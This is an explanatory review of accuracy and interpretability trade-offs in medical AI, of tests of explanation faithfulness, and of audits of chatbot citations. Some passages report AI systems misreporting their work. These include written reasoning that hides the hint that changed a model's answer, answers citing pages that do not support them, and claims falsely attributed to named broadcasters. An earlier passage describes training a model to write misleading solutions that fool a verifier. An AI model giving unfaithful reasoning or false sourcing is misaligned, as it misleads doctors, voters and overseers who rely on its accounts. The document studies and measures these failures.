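On 55 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, the best variant was right 82.88% of the time, compared with 83.05% for a single TabICL model and 83.33% for an average of many TabICL models. It was therefore between 0.2 and 0.5 percentage points less accurate. But that variant spread its weight over so many training cases that nobody could look at them all. With only five cases, accuracy fell to 81.28%, about two points below the averaged TabICL. Tuning the number of cases recovered most of the loss, but each prediction then used about 12% of the training cases, which would mean looking up about 1,200 of 10,000 past patients.

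Even with five patients, the doctor can't see why the network treated them as similar. On a diabetes dataset, Miftachov and colleagues found that KernelICL picked neighbours whose blood glucose and body mass index were closer to the new patient's than those picked by an ordinary method, which measures similarity directly on the recorded facts. These are the main risk factors, so the choice seems sensible. KernelICL was also right for 116 of 154 test patients, compared with 106 for the ordinary method. But a check like this explains an opaque step after training, and the network might measure similarity less sensibly on other data.

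*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) introduces TICL³, a model that fits a separate linear formula for each patient. It starts with one formula fitted to the whole dataset and uses a newer version of TabICL to find up to 400 similar past cases. It then fits a correction to those cases and adds it to the first formula. The doctor gets a weight for each variable, and the model calculates the score from those weights.

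They tested it on four collections of datasets, which also allowed a direct comparison of percentages for other models:

| Model | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (opaque) | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| CatBoost (opaque) | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| TICL³ | 85.6% | 87.7% | 81.7% | 83.3% |
| EBM | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
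| Logistic regression | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |

TICL³ was 0.3 to 1.6 points behind the opaque TabICLv2 and ahead of CatBoost in every collection. The EBM was 1.4 to 5.1 points behind TabICLv2 but roughly matched CatBoost in two of the four collections. Logistic regression was 6 to 11 points behind, far more than the zero difference in the 2019 medical review. The two results don't contradict each other, because the datasets here come from many fields and the opaque model is much newer.

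Eisenberg and colleagues used at most 1,600 training rows per dataset, so the figures may not hold for a health system with a million records. They also tested the models on 119 datasets where the task was to predict a quantity. On these, the EBM's typical error was about 25% higher than TabICLv2's, and TICL³'s was about 8% higher, so additive models again did worse on quantities.

TICL³'s formula accurately describes only the last step of the prediction. Eisenberg and colleagues warn that a variable with a weight of zero may still have affected the prediction, because it may have influenced which past cases the network picked. Suppose the network treats asthmatics as similar to other people who did well. The formula could then give a low risk with no weight on asthma. A doctor looking for the asthma mistake would not find it in the formula, but would find it on an EBM's asthma curve.

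Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, kept a neural network but broke its internal signals into simpler ones and looked for a short rule to describe each. On seven datasets, the resulting model did about as well as the original network, but it did worse than XGBoost, which adds up decision trees, on six. The gap with XGBoost was more than six points on the F1 score for a forest-cover dataset. Each prediction depended on about three signals for spam detection but about 115 for forest cover, where a person would have to read that many rules. Some rules describe less than half of the cases that strongly activate their signal.

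These newer designs lose only a little accuracy, partly because they leave more of the computation to an opaque network. An EBM loses more accuracy on these benchmarks, but people can read the whole model.

### Medical images

An X-ray has pixels instead of columns for age or blood pressure, so a scoring system or additive model can't use it directly. Developers usually use a neural network to process the image and then force its output through a step people can understand.

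In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, a network first estimates a list of named features, and a simpler second part makes the prediction from those estimates alone. One such model graded the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays using features such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. Its typical error was 0.42 grades, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network, so interpretability did not reduce accuracy on this task. In identifying 200 bird species from photographs, the bottleneck model was wrong about 20% of the time and the ordinary network about 17.5%.

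The knee result probably depends heavily on the task, since radiologists already grade arthritis by looking at features like bone spurs. For a disease without such a list of features, the bottleneck could discard information that nobody has named. The design also needs experts to label the features in thousands of training images, but it lets a doctor correct the model. When Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist correcting two features on each knee X-ray, the error fell to about 0.3.

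Prototype models classify an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images, so the reason for a classification is that "this patch looks like that one". Chen, Li and colleagues reported in 2019 that their version lost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy on bird photographs. People can see which patches the model matched, but they have to guess whether the match was based on colour, shape or texture.

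A larger medical test concerns Mirai, an opaque model that estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from her mammograms. In 2024, Donnelly and colleagues published AsymMirai, which keeps Mirai's image-processing layers but replaces the rest with a comparison of the left and right breasts. AsymMirai gives a higher risk estimate the more the same area differs between the two breasts, and a radiologist can see which area it was.

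One study tested AsymMirai, an interpretable model, and Mirai, an opaque one, on 210,067 mammograms from 81,824 patients. AsymMirai had an AUC of 0.79 for cancer within one year and 0.66 for cancer within five years, compared with 0.84 and 0.71 for Mirai. AsymMirai's AUC was 0.92 in a subgroup of 183 patients for whom it repeatedly picked out the same area over several years. This consistency could help doctors decide when to rely on the model, but the subgroup is small.

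The loss of 0.05 is larger than most of the differences in the pneumonia study, and screening programmes examine millions of women. Still, asymmetry alone accounts for a surprising amount of what Mirai can do. Radiologists already look for asymmetry, so they can judge whether the area is suspicious, but they can't follow how the layers taken from Mirai turned the pixels into features to compare.

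### Language models

Language models are much harder to make readable, because the same part of the network often contributes to many unrelated tasks. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers reported an attempt to prevent this by training small models in which almost all of the weights were zero. Each part then connects to only a few others, so people can trace how the model does simple things. For example, the researchers traced how a model closes quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A handful of components detect the opening mark and copy its type at the end.

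These models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, so on a fixed budget they would be far weaker. The researchers could trace how small models did small tasks, but this is still far from being able to trace how a commercial chatbot answers a question about a drug or an election.

Other designs make only part of a language model readable and lose less accuracy. In a Backpack model, which Hewitt and colleagues described in 2023, each word has several fixed meanings that people can inspect and change. The model predicts the next word from a weighted sum of these meanings. One Backpack needed about a third more weights than an ordinary model to do about as well (170 million versus 124 million). But an ordinary opaque network sets how much each meaning counts in a given sentence, much as KernelICL's network determines which patients are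 similar.

Developers can also leave the model opaque and train it to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with school mathematics problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to judge whether a solution was correct. They then trained a larger model, rewarding it in some rounds for correct solutions that the verifier rated as correct, and in other rounds for wrong solutions that it rated as correct. They trained the verifier further on these misleading solutions and repeated the process.

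Over the rounds of training, people with little time to read became better at judging whether the larger model's solutions were right. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the solutions became more accurate but harder for people to check. Training for checkability improved accuracy about half as much as training for correctness alone, a loss they call a legibility tax.

The models tested are far weaker than today's, so the loss in accuracy may be different now. The experiment tested only whether people could check the solutions, not whether the written steps reflected how the model reached its answers. School mathematics is also an easy case because a reader can verify every step without outside information, while a voter who asks when registration closes needs another source to check the answer.

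### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how much effort researchers put into each model. In the TabArena ratings, the EBM is almost level with XGBoost at default settings (1,192 against 1,209), but XGBoost leads by more after tuning and averaging (1,254 against 1,359). Two careful researchers could therefore compare the same methods on the same data and disagree about whether the EBM is much less accurate.

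The same happens in comparisons between interpretable models. IGANN's developers reported that their model, an additive model built with neural networks, could beat EBMs. Billa and colleagues found that EBMs were often better, and think the results differed because the earlier study had not let EBMs use pairs of variables. People who introduce a new method tend to spend more time getting it to work than they spend on its rivals.

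The accuracy gap also depends on the choice of datasets. A few datasets in the 90-dataset comparison had very large gaps, so including or dropping them could change the average considerably. That collection also contained simulated data, which Billa and colleagues excluded because an artificial formula can unfairly favor one kind of model. With the same EBM software, Eisenberg and colleagues found a loss of 1.4 points in one collection and 5.1 in another.

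Studies also differ in what they count as interpretable. Most researchers assume that the type of model determines whether it is interpretable, and don't ask anyone to use it. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested this assumption with two interpretable and two opaque types of model. One task was to find students in Portugal at risk of failing, and the other was to estimate house prices in Washington state so that tax assessors would know which homes to inspect.

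Participants saw the details of a student or a house and had to predict the model's output. They also had to name the variable that mattered most to a given output. Their performance on these tasks showed no statistically significant difference between interpretable and opaque models. Extra information helped participants only when it didn't confuse them. Those who saw a diagram of a decision tree, for example, often named the variable at the top as the most important even when it wasn't, despite detailed instructions.

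This suggests that a tree is not automatically understandable. But predicting a model's usual output is easier than finding a rare mistake like the asthma rule, so an interpretable model may still help an expert who checks it before use, even if it does little for someone who sees a single prediction.

Bell and colleagues also compared accuracy, and the result depended on how they measured it. The opaque and interpretable models were correct about equally often. The opaque models did better on precision among the top 25%, which is the share of students ranked in the highest-risk quarter who really were at risk. This measure matters if a school can offer tutoring to only a quarter of its students.

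A gain in AUC may likewise change many decisions or none. Suppose three of a hospital's ten patients will get worse, and the hospital gives its four beds to the patients with the highest predicted risk.

| Model | Ranks of the three patients who get worse | AUC | How many of them get a bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2nd, 3rd and 6th | 0.76 | 2 |
| B | 1st, 2nd and 6th | 0.86 | 2 |
| C | 2nd, 3rd and 4th | 0.86 | 3 |

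Model B has a much higher AUC than model A, but if it only reorders the top four patients, the same people get the beds. Model C has the same AUC as model B but identifies one more patient who needs care. If only model A were interpretable, switching to C might save a life, but switching to B would give up interpretability without changing who gets a bed.

*General Pitfalls* recommends starting with a simple model and choosing a complex one only if the gain is both statistically significant and relevant in practice. Most of the benchmarks above can help establish statistical significance. To judge practical relevance, a hospital has to count how many of its own patients would get different treatment and assess whether they would be better off.

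## Tests of whether explanations match the model

A hospital that chooses an opaque model for its accuracy can add an after-the-fact explanation, but it needs to know whether the explanation matches how the model produced its output. Because nobody has a correct explanation to compare it with, researchers change the model, its input or its internal signals, and check whether the explanation and the output respond as they should.

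### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

A feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to a prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best-known method, SHAP, which adapts a rule from game theory for sharing winnings among players. To explain a prediction about a patient, SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, adds the patient's facts one at a time, and records how much each fact changes the expected prediction. The size of each change can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders.

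Suppose a pneumonia model uses only two facts and gives these risks of death:

| | Under 65 | 65 or older |
|---|---|---|
| No asthma | 10% | 30% |
| Asthma | 25% | 25% |

If the four groups are equally common, the average risk is 22.5%. For a 70-year-old with asthma, the model predicts 25%. Someone who knew only her age would expect 27.5%, the average of 30% and 25%. The SHAP values are then:

| Order of the facts | Change due to asthma | Change due to age |
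|---|---|---|
| Asthma, then age | +2.5 | 0 |
| Age, then asthma | −2.5 | +5 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0 | +2.5 |

Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only method that explains a prediction as a sum and meets three conditions. The values must add up to the gap between the prediction and the average, which is 2.5 points here. A missing fact must get a value of zero. If the model changes so that a fact contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other facts are, its value must not fall.

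Asthma's SHAP value of zero is still misleading. Asthma alone determines the model's prediction of 25% risk for this patient, and without asthma the model would have predicted 30%. The value is zero only because two effects of opposite sign cancel out.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with the same structure, in which the variable that determines the output gets 0 and the other gets 0.25. The paper proposes keeping the averaging but replacing the expected prediction with a logical test of which facts guarantee the output. In a simple version, asthma would get all the credit and age would get none.

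Twenty inputs have about a million possible subsets, so most tools estimate SHAP values rather than calculate them exactly. These tools often treat the inputs as unrelated, which means they may run the model on unlikely patients, such as a 25-year-old with dementia.

### A limit on what attributions can reveal

People often use attributions to answer "what if" questions, such as whether a patient's risk would fall if her blood pressure were lower. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large family of methods can't reliably answer them. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

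- Completeness: the values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for a set of comparison cases, called the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model just adds up a separate function of each input, each input's value depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a baseline case to the patient's case.

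The theorem also assumes that the input can vary continuously around the patient's value and that some of the baseline lies outside the range in question. It further assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near that value with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks are.

Now take two things the model might do near this patient. Perhaps the risk rises with blood pressure, or perhaps it falls. For any rule that chooses between them using only the attribution,

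specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here specificity is the chance that the rule correctly recognises the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the chance that it correctly recognises the second. Each is calculated for the model on which the rule does worst by that measure. No rule can guarantee a better result than tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 for both.

If a model's only input is blood pressure, completeness requires the attribution to equal the prediction minus the model's average prediction. When two models both give a patient a 30% risk and both average 20%, both attributions are +10 percentage points. This holds even if one model's risk is rising at the patient's blood pressure and the other's is falling, as long as their predictions at other blood pressures keep the averages equal.

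This is a worst-case result that might not hold for real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied a family of simple curves, and showed that the attribution would have the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight real datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance at identifying which direction of change would raise the output and whether an input mattered much. Methods that use only the model's behaviour close to the case could do better on simple tables, but every method was close to chance on images.

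The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods work well. But *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions can fail even for very simple functions when a group of inputs is correlated, and suggests scoring the group as a whole.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that people decide exactly what they want to know, then change the input and rerun the model many times. This gives a reliable answer, but only about the changes they try.

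### Randomising the model

A heat map is an attribution for an image, with colours in place of numbers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network to memorise them. A network trained on shuffled diagnoses, for example, has not learned to recognise disease. If its heat maps look like those of a network trained on the correct diagnoses, the maps can't be showing how the correctly trained network recognises disease.

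The methods that passed were the plain gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the output, and Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from one of the network's last layers. Guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM, because its maps barely changed. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using any trained model.

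After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of the network, the integrated gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird, but the pattern of positive and negative values had changed completely. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily have taken them for a sensible explanation.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticised the test itself in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They showed that maps made of random noise get excellent scores, since one patch of noise looks nothing like the next. They also explained why a faithful map might fail. If the lower layers ignore the surface of a lake, randomising the upper layers can't make the lake important, so a faithful map should leave it blank before and after, but the test penalises maps that stay the same. In their experiments, guided backpropagation did badly on the randomisation test but clearly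 beat the plain gradient when they covered parts of the image.

The result also depends on the choice of images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the randomisation test on these pictures. The test can therefore expose a method that ignores the model altogether, but it is a poor way to rank methods that don't.

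### Removing the parts that supposedly matter

A deletion test changes the image while keeping the model fixed. Suppose a model gives an X-ray a 90% probability of pneumonia. Covering the tenth of the image that one heat map ranks highest lowers the probability to 30%, but covering the tenth that another map ranks highest lowers it only to 80%. The first map is more faithful by this test. An insertion test instead starts with a blurred image and restores the top-ranked parts first.

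The test can mislead because an X-ray with grey squares on it is unlike anything in the model's training data, so the probability may fall just because the image is unusual. The test can also miss evidence the model used. If both lungs show pneumonia, covering one may not change the probability.

Researchers can also compare explanation methods with one another. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods across eight models and four datasets. Of the data scientists interviewed for the paper, 84% had come across conflicting explanations in their daily work. When two methods rank different factors as the most important, a doctor can't treat both as the main reason for the prediction. Agreement between methods is limited evidence that their explanations match the model, because methods built on similar assumptions can make the same mistake.

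### Heat maps on medical images

The best-known medical study, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021), compared heat maps with radiologists' markings. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as fluid around the lungs. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings, to show how well experts agree with one another. Seven methods were used to produce heat maps from a neural network, locating the same findings.

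Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods. On average, its overlap with the reference outlines was 26.6% lower than that of the second group of radiologists. For lung lesions, which are often small, it was 76.2% lower. Grad-CAM's overlap was higher than the radiologists' for two findings, including consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Low resolution may be part of the problem, since Grad-CAM produces a 14-by-14 grid that software stretches over an image about 2,000 pixels wide.

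The model detected tubes, pacemakers and other devices with an AUC of 0.969, yet the map's strongest point fell on the device only 36% of the time. Saporta and colleagues explain that the model may have relied on something else in the image, as the map showed, or it may have relied on the device and the map was wrong. Comparing a map with a radiologist's outline can't distinguish these cases, because it tests whether the map makes medical sense, not whether it shows what the model relied on.

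Later work on three-dimensional scans has the same ambiguity. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a standard network without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 highlighted the slice containing the lesion, and none highlighted the lesion's core.

Deletion tests address faithfulness more directly, but many developers don't run them, or run them on very few images. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 124 imaging studies from 2019 to 2024, found that standard ways of evaluating explanations were still scarce. The deletion test in *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification* used 20 images, five per class. For glaucoma, the model's average confidence was 0.33 as the marked regions were removed and 0.45 as they were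 restored, as a faithful map should produce. For cataract, the figures were 0.64 and 0.62. Both results are weak evidence because the samples were so small.

*Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the recent tests, studied cancer pathology models that read digital slides of tissue. Such a model cuts a slide into thousands of patches and combines them into one prediction, such as whether there is a tumour or how long the patient will survive. Because these models accept any number of patches, the researchers could remove patches completely instead of covering them.

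Researchers ranked the patches of each slide by their importance on the heat map and removed them 1% at a time, once starting with the most important and once starting with the least important. A map's score was the model's average output in the second run minus its average output in the first. Averages of 0.8 in the second run and 0.3 in the first, for example, would give a score of 0.5. A random map should score about zero.

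Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues repeated this for six explanation methods in 60 settings, combining ten datasets, two ways of encoding the patches and three types of model. The most common heat maps in this field show "attention", the weight the model gives each patch when combining them. In most settings, attention maps did about as badly as random ones. Three other methods did consistently better, including simply running the model on each patch alone. But the best method depended on the type of model and the task, so a hospital can't rely on a single overall ranking to choose one.

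These heat maps cover only the part of the model that combines the patches, not the separate large network that first turns each patch into numbers.

*Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (Costa da Silva, 2026) compared explanation methods for the simpler task of finding breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. The study used three neural networks and small image patches from a public benchmark, 2,847 of which had pathologists' outlines. One method, LIME, hides random parts of an image thousands of times and fits a simple formula to the model's outputs.

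| Explanation method | Overlap with pathologists' outlines (best network) | Average fall in probability when deleting top-ranked pixels (three networks) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| LIME, average of three versions | 0.49 | 0.53 | 31.7 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 | 14.2 |
| LIME with a fixed grid | 0.44 | 0.49 | 8.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

The overlap is the area that both the method and the pathologist marked, divided by the area that either marked. Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, agreed best with the pathologists, while SHAP did best on the deletion test. A hospital's choice of method would therefore depend on which test it used.

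The methods also disagreed with each other. If each method marked 100 pixels, the most similar pair would share about 71 and the least similar pair about 52. Costa da Silva suggests showing pathologists the regions marked by at least two of the three most similar methods. That would probably remove some quirks of individual methods, but pathologists have not yet tested whether it helps them.

Costa da Silva also found that networks with a higher AUC had maps closer to the pathologists' outlines, and took this as a sign that the networks had learned real features of disease. The evidence for this is thin, because the comparison covers only three networks and leaves out every patch they got wrong, where a doctor would most need a good explanation.

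### Written reasoning

Many chatbots now write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers usually test whether this reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to the question. Suppose a model is given a multiple-choice question about a patient with chest pain and answers "heart attack". The researchers ask again, adding that a professor thinks the answer is acid reflux, and the model switches its answer to match. If its written reasoning discusses only the patient's symptoms, it has left out the hint that changed the answer. The score is the share of such switches in which the reasoning mentions the hint.

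In 2025, Anthropic researchers added six kinds of hint to two sets of general-knowledge and science questions. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), the reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Further training that rewarded correct answers made such mentions slightly more common, but the improvement then levelled off. Both models are now old, and current ones may do better or worse.

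Medical questions suit such tests because a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter is a kind of hint. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) studies this problem. A chatbot that follows the letter but mentions only symptoms in its explanation would give the doctor what looks like an independent second opinion.

Researchers disagree about what it proves when a model's reasoning doesn't mention the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) takes the sceptical view in its title, while *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to take the patient's heartburn more seriously. If the written argument about heartburn then produces the answer, the reasoning is incomplete but still describes a real step.

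A model may also mention a hint that had no effect on it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* therefore uses a second language model to judge the reasoning instead of searching for keywords, so the score depends partly on that second model.

In another test, from 2023, Anthropic researchers cut models' written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, it probably didn't depend on the written reasoning. Answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

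All these tests require written reasoning that can be examined. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

### Changing signals inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal signals instead of relying on the explanation it generates. At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as a list of thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything alone. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts this list into a longer one in which most entries are zero (*SAEScientist-Bench*, 2026). The entries are called features, and people can often label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One feature might be active whenever a report mentions fluid around the lungs.

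The label records a correlation, and the feature may have no effect on the output. To find out, researchers switch the feature off or strengthen it, which is called steering, and see what changes. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering affected different inputs differently and sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect.

*Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) describes the first use of such steering on models that write reports about medical images. Its experiments changed one feature at a time and used an automatic scoring tool to see which types of clinical error became more or less common. This identified features that control particular types of error, and the procedure also worked on CheXOne, a medical model tuned with reinforcement learning. This is better evidence than a label because it shows that the features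 affect the reports, but it doesn't fully explain why a model described one patient's scan as it did.

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reported a more discouraging result. None of the internal methods it tested could correct a language model's errors, even though the model's internal signals represented the right information almost perfectly. One method raised the model's hazard-related features to the average level they had when it correctly recognised a hazard, or to twice that level. An auditor who read only the internal signals might have concluded that the model would act on them.

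### When a test passes or fails for the wrong reason

A heat map can correctly show what a model relies on and still disagree with experts, because the model itself is faulty. For example, an X-ray model might learn to recognise a hospital's label in the corner of the image, because that hospital treats sicker patients. A heat map that marked the label would do well in a deletion test, since covering the label would change the prediction, but it would not match a radiologist's outline of the diseased area. Developers who judged heat maps only by how well they matched radiologists' outlines might discard the one that revealed the fault.

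Failures can also come from mistakes in the test. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes such a mistake in an audit of a very small artificial model. The software matched each feature to a direction inside the model but ignored whether the match was positive or negative. As a result, it pushed one feature in the wrong direction, and because the model's last step cut the result off at zero, the test recorded an effect of exactly 0.0. After the sign was corrected, the effect was positive. A mistake like this would be much harder to notice in a medical model, where nobody knows the true answer in advance.

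A method that passes a sound test on average may still fail on the particular slide a pathologist is reading. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues' deletion test can also score a single slide, by rerunning part of the model about 200 times, so a hospital could in principle check a heat map before showing it to anyone. A hint test can't check individual answers in this way, because it works only when researchers have planted the hint themselves. When a chatbot answers a patient's real question, nobody knows beforehand which influences should appear in its reasoning.

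## Audits of the sources AI systems cite on health, news and voting

A reader who can't tell whether a chatbot's written reasoning is faithful can still open the page it cites and look for the answer there. Chatbots that search the web usually link to sources, so these are probably the grounds most people now get for an AI system's answers. Researchers who followed the links on health and news questions often found pages that did not support the statements they were cited for. Audits of answers to voters' questions have mostly checked whether the answers were correct and what kinds of websites they cited.

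### Scoring source support

To measure source support, an auditor splits an answer into separate statements, finds the citations attached to each one, and reads the cited pages to judge whether they back it. This gives two scores:

- share of statements supported = statements backed by their citations ÷ all statements
- share of citations that support = citations that back their statement ÷ all citations

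Researchers also call these citation recall and citation precision. Suppose a voter asks how to vote by post and gets an answer of four sentences:

| Sentence | Cited pages | What the auditor finds there | Statement supported? | Citations that support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The registration deadline is 5 October. | Election office | The same date | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| You can request a postal ballot online. | Election office, a newspaper, a campaign site | Only the election office mentions online requests | Yes | 1 of 3 |
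| You can post your ballot on election day. | County website | Ballots must arrive by election day | No | 0 of 1 |
| You don't need a witness. | None | – | No | – |

Two of the four statements have support (50%), and two of the five citations provide it (40%). A voter who followed the third statement would lose their vote. The fourth may be true, but the voter can't check it from the answer.

A chatbot can do well on one score and poorly on the other. If it wrote four sentences and cited a source only for the safest one, it could score 100% on citations and 25% on statements. A chatbot that attached twenty pages to every sentence might have support for every sentence, but the reader would have to search the pages to find it. Some auditors are stricter and pass an answer only if every statement in it has support.

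The result also depends on how the auditor splits the text. If a sentence gives a deadline and a way to register, but the cited page confirms only the deadline, the auditor counts zero supported statements out of one when treating the sentence as a whole, or one out of two after splitting it. A supported statement can still be false. If the election office's page dates from the previous election, the first sentence in the table is fully supported but gives the wrong deadline.

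*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) was an early large study of this kind. People checked answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat to 1,450 questions. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The share of fully supported sentences ranged from 11% for YouChat to 69% for Perplexity. Answers people rated as more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations, partly because the best-supported answers stayed close to the wording of their sources. Companies have since replaced or rebuilt these products, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

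### Medical answers and automated judges

Checking thousands of citations by hand is slow, and medical ones need an expert. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, therefore gave most of the work to a language model. Their program, SourceCheckup, works roughly like this:

1. It puts a medical question to a chatbot and asks for sources.
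2. A language model splits the answer into statements.
3. The program downloads the text of each cited page.
4. The language model judges whether that text backs each statement.

One audit tested seven models on 800 questions, which produced about 58,000 statement-source pairs. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by their sources, and some sources contradicted the answer. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

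GPT-4o's unsupported statements seem to have been concentrated in some of its answers. If each statement had an independent 70% chance of being supported, only 17% of answers with five statements would be fully supported, but about half of GPT-4o's answers were.

Doctors checked a sample of the program's judgements, which matched their consensus 88% of the time, about as often as the doctors agreed with each other. That is accurate enough for estimating an average. For example, if citations support 70 of 100 statements and the program misjudges 12% of both the supported and the unsupported ones, it would count about 65 as supported.

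The stricter measure, the share of fully supported answers, is more sensitive to such mistakes. If the program wrongly rejected 12% of supported statements at random, an answer with five supported statements would pass only 53% of the time. The real errors are probably less random, since many will be borderline cases on which doctors also disagree. But this measure is still less certain than the share of supported statements.

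GPT-4o is now several generations old. Newer evidence comes from the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. 60% of American adults say they read these summaries, and the New York Times commissioned a study of them in early 2026. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports that between 37% and 56% of the answers in that study cited sources that did not support them, depending on the model Google was using. The study used general questions, so the rate for medical ones could be higher or lower.

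The search-analytics company SE Ranking checked which sites the summaries cited in more than 50,000 health searches from Germany in late 2025. YouTube was cited most, with about 4% of all citations. This doesn't show that the summaries were wrong, since hospitals and doctors also publish on YouTube, but a patient would have to work out who made each video.

### News answers graded by journalists

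The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest audits of news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions, such as how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, came from real searches. Each prompt included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the block.

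According to the EBU, 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to these questions, without the assistants' names attached. They judged each answer on five criteria:

- accuracy, including any direct quotes
- whether the sources backed the claims
- whether the answer kept opinion separate from fact
- whether it added opinions of its own and attributed them to the broadcaster
- whether it gave enough context for a non-expert

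For each criterion, reviewers recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. An accuracy problem was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Project teams then checked that the evidence supported each significant issue.

Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 31% had one with sourcing. The assistants differed a great deal:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant issue with factual accuracy |
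|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini had by far the worst sourcing but the fewest serious factual errors (leaving quotes aside), so its rank would depend on which of the two an audit checked. Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant sourcing issue falls from 31% to 18%.

These percentages also cover more than unsupported statements. Journalists gave each answer a single sourcing grade, and having no direct links counted as a significant issue. 42% of Gemini's answers had none. Gemini also often named a source without linking to it. In an answer about the Los Angeles fires, it attributed several points to CBC News, the Canadian broadcaster, but none of its five links led there. The EBU suspects that Gemini did this because it had been asked to use a particular broadcaster.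 Ordinary users rarely ask for that, so they may see this fault less often.

The other assistants had subtler problems. ChatGPT answered a Swiss broadcaster's question about China's exports with many figures that were in neither of its two sources. Perplexity told the Georgian broadcaster GPB that, according to GPB's website, Elon Musk had not given a Nazi salute, but the website had not covered the story. Perplexity also listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about the Gulf of Mexico, but referred to only three of them. One of the others was about a mumps outbreak in 2012. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations".

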